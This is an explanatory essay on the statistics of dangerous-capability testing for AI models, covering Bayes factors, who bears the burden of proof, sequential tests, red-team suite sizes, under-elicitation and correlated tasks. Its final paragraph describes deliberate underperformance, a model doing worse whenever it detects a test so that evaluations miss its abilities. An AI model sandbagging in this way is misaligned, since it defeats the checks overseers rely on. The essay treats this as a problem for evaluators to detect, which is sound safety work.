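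Conventional tests leave this judgement about the harm of each error implicit in the error rate. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticises medical trials for fixing the chance of wrongly rejecting the null at 5%, a convention that the theory of testing does not justify. If a run of failures is enough to reject a fixed success rate at the 5% level, BF01 is at least 20. At equal prior odds, the convention therefore amounts to treating a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Evaluators who think the ratio is 100 should use a 1% test.

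### The burden of proof

Before anyone has run a test, BF01 is 1. If wrongly clearing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as wrongly restricting a safe one, and the prior odds are equal, a no-capability verdict requires a BF01 above 100. An untested model therefore gets safeguards, and the developer has the burden of proving that it lacks the capability.

A rule that requires safeguards only when BF10 reaches 10 puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects a danger, so an untested or badly tested model passes. This rule and the cost-weighted rule disagree whenever BF01 is above 0.1 but no more than 100, which covers most small tests. For example, one success in 20 attempts, with a floor rate of 2% and a flat prior, gave a BF01 of 5.7. The cost-weighted rule would require safeguards for that model, and the BF10 rule would not.

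Putting the burden on the developer makes sense when a miss could kill many people and the safeguards have fairly small downsides. Anthropic did this when it applied strong biological safeguards to Claude Mythos 5.1 despite judging the model below the threshold. The argument is weaker if the safeguards also block valuable work, such as vaccine research or finding software flaws before criminals do. *F* is then larger, and evaluators should count it in full instead of treating false alarms as harmless.

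### The error that a large Bayes factor prevents

Bayes factors do come with a guarantee about errors, but it mainly protects against false alarms. Suppose the null is a single value, such as a floor rate of 2%, and the null is true. Each possible result *x* occurs with probability P(*x* | null) and produces a BF10 of P(*x* | capability) / P(*x* | null). The average BF10 is therefore

Σ P(*x* | null) × P(*x* | capability) / P(*x* | null) = Σ P(*x* | capability) = 1.

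When the null is true, BF10 is never negative and averages 1. It therefore can't reach 10 more than a tenth of the time, because those cases alone would push the average above 1. In general, the probability under the null that BF10 reaches 1/*a* is at most *a*.

*A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) traces this "universal bound" to work from the 1960s and notes that it holds for any prior under the alternative, however wide. The bound also holds if testers check the Bayes factor after every run and stop as soon as it is large enough. But a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true null eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

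This guarantee requires a stricter test. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) gives a formula for an average score with a normal prior of width 1. For the 100 novices, the average must be about 3.3 standard errors from zero before BF10 reaches 20, compared with 1.96 for a conventional 5% test. The bound is also often conservative. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses why, and shows how testers can sometimes use a lower cut-off without losing the guarantee.

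The guarantee fails if the statistical model is wrong, for example because the testers treat dependent runs as independent. Grünwald and colleagues also show that most Bayes factors lose the guarantee when the null covers more than one possibility. In an uplift trial, "no uplift" allows any success rate that both groups share, so the bound generally holds only on average over the prior on that rate. Special choices of prior can restore the guarantee.

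Even where the bound holds, it limits false findings of capability, which are less dangerous than missed ones. Suppose evaluators run 20 attempts, use a floor rate of 2% and a flat prior, and require safeguards if BF10 reaches 10. Three successes give a BF10 of only 7.4, so safeguards are required only after four or more. A model at the floor rate gets that many just 0.06% of the time, far below the 10% maximum set by the bound. But a model that succeeds in 15% of its attempts gets three or fewer successes 65% of the time, so the rule usually wouldn't require safeguards for it.

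A corresponding bound applies to misses. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that if capability is real, BF01 reaches 1/*b* with probability at most *b*. When the capability hypothesis covers many success rates, the bound holds only on average over the prior. Under a flat prior, the average probability that a capable model reaches a BF01 of 11 after ten runs is 1/11, the most the bound allows. For a model with a 1% success rate, the probability is 90%.

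A vague prior leaves the guarantee against false alarms intact but weakens the one against misses, because it averages weakly capable models, which evaluators are likely to miss, with strong ones they would easily catch. If "capability" means one fixed rate, the guarantee against misses holds in full for a model with that rate, because there is nothing to average. Polson and Zantedeschi point out that the two guarantees are unequal in practice. Testers can limit false alarms by specifying only the null, but to limit misses they must say what a capable model would do.

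### Making capability the hypothesis to refute

Evaluators can directly control misses by swapping the roles of the hypotheses. "Capable at the threshold rate or above" becomes the null, and the developer has to refute it.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi in 2026, describes a test in which evaluators choose a threshold success rate, run *n* independent trials and count *k* successes. For a 5% test, they conclude that the true rate is below the threshold if a model exactly at the threshold would have at most a 5% chance of *k* or fewer successes. Models above the threshold are even less likely to pass, so the chance of wrongly passing any model at or above the threshold is at most 5%, without assuming a prior.

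This test doesn't have to fail a model for a single success. For a threshold of 10%, evaluators could choose any of these designs in advance:

| Successes allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a model at the 10% threshold passes | Chance that a model at a 2% floor rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 88% |

All three designs protect the public about equally well. The longer tests mainly benefit the developer of a harmless model, which would otherwise have a 44% chance of failing because of lucky guesses or grading errors. This gives developers a reason to pay for more runs, whereas under a flat prior they benefit from stopping after nine failed runs.

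A test this short can also be too small to support any finding of no capability. Ruling out a 10% success rate takes at least 29 runs, so ten runs can't do it even if all of them fail. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply their statistical tests to published results and find that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities relied on tests too small to support their conclusions at the thresholds their policy claims imply.

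They also adapt a method from the 1940s, the *sequential probability ratio test*, which lets evaluators stop early. After each run, evaluators update the ratio of the probability of the results so far at one fixed rate to their probability at another. They stop when the ratio crosses either of two boundaries set by the acceptable error rates.

Suppose the two rates are the 10% threshold and the 2% floor, and evaluators accept a 5% chance of clearing a model at the threshold and a 10% chance of finding the capability in a model at the floor. Each failed run multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the floor by 0.98/0.90 = 1.09, and each success divides it by 5. Evaluators clear a model after about 34 consecutive failed runs. One success postpones that by about 20 runs, and two successes in the first 13 runs lead to a finding of capability. A model at the floor rate has a 50% chance of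 no successes in the first 34 runs.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. *AgentAssay* (2026), which uses the method to detect whether an AI agent has got worse, gives an example with a larger reduction. A fixed test needs about 109 trials to distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one. The sequential test averages about 52 trials if the rate is still 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%. Running fewer trials matters most for long attacks and other tests where every run is expensive.

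Testing many capabilities raises the chance of at least one error. If a model is at the threshold on ten independent abilities, ten separate 5% tests have a 40% chance of wrongly clearing it on at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For ten abilities and a 10% threshold, this raises the required run of failures from 29 to 51. A developer needs the correction to publish ten separate verdicts, but not to publish a single verdict that requires the model to pass every test, because a model with a dangerous ability can get that verdict only if the test for that ability misses it.

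Zhou and colleagues test two opposing nulls on the same data. They study weaknesses in AI systems generally, such as a type of question on which accuracy falls below a set level. One null is that the system has no such weakness. The other is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find one. Rejecting the first null shows that the system has a weakness, while rejecting the second shows only that it has passed this particular audit. If the evidence rejects neither null, the question stays open, and in a capability test safeguards should then be required. Their procedure sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

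It has been proved that passing an audit certifies a system as a whole only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that exists, so a weak auditor's failure to find one is very little evidence that there are none.

### Comparing two fixed rates

Kaur keeps the Bayes factor but removes the prior on the success rate. The analysis compares two fixed rates of harmful output in red-team tests, in which people or programs try to get such output from a model. One rate is unacceptable, and the other is a lower, acceptable rate, usually half as large.

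This is a harder comparison than one with zero. If a model produces nothing harmful in 100 tries, BF01 is 2.7 for a rate of zero against 1%, but only 1.7 for 0.5% against 1%. The number of clean trials required increases accordingly:

| Claim | Unacceptable rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model at the unacceptable rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
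| BF01 of 10 in favour of half that rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| BF01 of 100 in favour of half that rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur audited eight public test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to support the weakest of these claims for a rate of 1%, but none is for a rate of 0.1%. With AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result 59% of the time. When used to compare two models, the suites had only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

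The audit shows what tests of a given size can establish. It doesn't show how good these suites are, because Kaur assumed the rates of harmful output and the suites measure different things. One of them, XSTest, measures how often models refuse safe requests.

Comparing the unacceptable rate with half that rate makes sense for harmful replies, which even a well-behaved chatbot occasionally produces. It is less suitable for a capability such as making a virus. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time is still capable, so showing that its rate is 0.5% rather than 1% wouldn't justify a no-capability verdict. Evaluators should instead compare the unacceptable rate with zero or the floor rate.

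The choice also affects how to interpret a single success. With 520 prompts, one harmful reply favours the 0.5% rate over the 1% rate by about 7 to 1, because we would expect two or three even at the lower rate. But Kaur notes that if the question is whether the model can produce the output at all, one reproducible success is strong evidence of that capability, and failures, however many, are almost no evidence against it.

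### When every run can fail for the same reason

All these calculations assume that a capable model gets a new chance to succeed on every run, but under-elicitation can make it fail every time.

Let *u* be the probability that the test completely fails to bring out the ability of a capable model. Otherwise, the model has some success rate with a prior, and the marginal likelihood of *n* failures is *m*. The probability of *n* failures from a capable model is then *u* + (1 − *u*)*m*, and

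BF01 = 1 / (*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*).

Since *m* can't be negative, BF01 can never exceed 1/*u*. With a flat prior, *m* is 1/(*n* + 1):

| Chance *u* that the test can't bring out the ability | 0 of 10 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | none |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

No prior on the success rate can raise the upper limit. If *u* is 10%, increasing the number of runs from 100 to 1,000 adds almost no evidence. With a cost ratio of 100, evaluators could give a no-capability verdict only if they already put the odds of no capability above 10 to 1.

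Allowing for under-elicitation also makes the choice of prior matter less. For 0 successes out of 100, a flat prior gives a BF01 of 101 and a Beta(1, 9) prior gives 12, an eightfold difference. If *u* is 10%, the figures are 9.2 and 5.7. The extreme Bayes factors depended on assuming that the test works, so allowing for the chance that it doesn't removes much of the distortion from a vague prior.

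The one-sided test has the same weakness. After 299 failures in a row, it rejects a success rate of 1% under the test conditions, but a model that would succeed with better tools can also fail all 299 attempts and pass.

### Few tasks, many runs

Repeating one task many times creates a similar limit. A capable hacking model might be unable to solve some networks however often it tries, because each requires a particular trick. Suppose a capable model would be stuck on 40% of tasks of a given kind. Any number of failures on one task of that kind then gives a BF01 of at most 1/0.4 = 2.5. Adding tasks raises the limit. If the tasks are independent, failures on five of them can give a BF01 of at most 2.5^5 = 98, and failures on six at most 244.

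Less extreme differences between tasks also weaken the evidence. Suppose a capable model's average success rate over many similar tasks is exactly 10%, but its rate on each task varies according to a Beta(0.9, 8.1) distribution. Results from the same task then have a correlation of 0.1. Here is how much 100 failures favour a rate of zero:

| Design | BF01 |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 38,000 |
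| 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 1,400 |
| One task, 100 runs | 10 |

Survey statisticians often handle such correlations by dividing the total number of runs by a *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation. The result is the effective number of independent runs. With a correlation of 0.1, ten runs on each of ten tasks count as 100/1.9, or about 53. Using that figure in an ordinary success-rate calculation would give a BF01 of about 260 instead of 1,400, though Kaur describes this method as only a rough approximation. It is better to model the differences between tasks directly, as Luettgau and colleagues do with hierarchical models.

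Published reports don't always contain enough information to do this. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but it counted prompts rather than responses, so readers can't calculate how often an individual response was harmful.

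Even varied tasks cover only part of what a model might do. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. Evaluators running a capability test need at least a reason to think the untested tasks resemble the tested ones.

### From failed steps to a failed attack

Some evaluators divide a long task into milestones and start the model at each one, because complete successes are too rare to measure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) re-examine a published test of this kind. Two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each attempted a four-milestone task, starting ten times from a prepared position at each milestone, and failed every time.

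Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one, if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps the milestones it has passed. The same 40 failures can therefore be fairly reassuring about the first kind of attack but almost useless for judging the second. A hacker who has gained access to a network often keeps it after the next step fails, so the limit of 10 may be closer to reality.

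Both figures assume that success at one milestone doesn't make success at the next more likely than the separate tests suggest. Suppose instead that the model happens to choose a good strategy in 10% of attacks, and that it passes every milestone in those attacks and none in the others. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a 10% success rate. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1% chance of completing both milestones, but the real chance is 10%.

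### Checking the test itself

Evaluators can estimate *u* by running the test on a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the ability, as Kaur recommends. If the test often fails to bring out the ability in the reference model, a new model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

A test must also distinguish capable models from incapable ones. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it gets none from a new model, the evidence favours "safe" by 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. If the campaign instead got harmful output from 85% of safe models, the same result would favour "safe" by only 1.5 to 1. In a capability test, the rate at which incapable models succeed (the floor rate) is usually low, so the main uncertainty is how often capable models succeed.

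If an expert tries to bring out the ability by sending a hundred prompts, choosing each based on earlier replies, the whole campaign counts as one trial. An independent repetition requires a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the earlier attempt.

Good controls are scarce, however. Suppose a test brings out the ability in all ten of ten capable reference models. With a flat prior on *u*, the expected value of *u* is 1/12, which limits BF01 to 12. Raising the limit above 100 would take 99 successful controls out of 99, and nobody has 99 different models known to be able to make a virus. Using several independent set-ups is more practical. If two set-ups each have a 10% chance of failing to bring out the ability, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1% and the limit rises to 100. If both set-ups miss the ability in the same 5% of capable models,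 the limit can't exceed 20.

Outsiders often have no way to estimate *u*. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that developers under-elicit their models and don't publish enough for others to tell how serious the problem is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns more generally that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on what a model can do.

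Deliberate underperformance is especially hard to detect with controls. If a model does worse whenever it detects signs of a test, it may fail every run, and more runs of the same kind won't reveal its ability. A reference model that doesn't behave this way would make the test look more reliable than it is. Evaluators would have to include the possibility of deliberate underperformance in *u*, using evidence from outside the test, such as how the model performs when there are no signs of a test.
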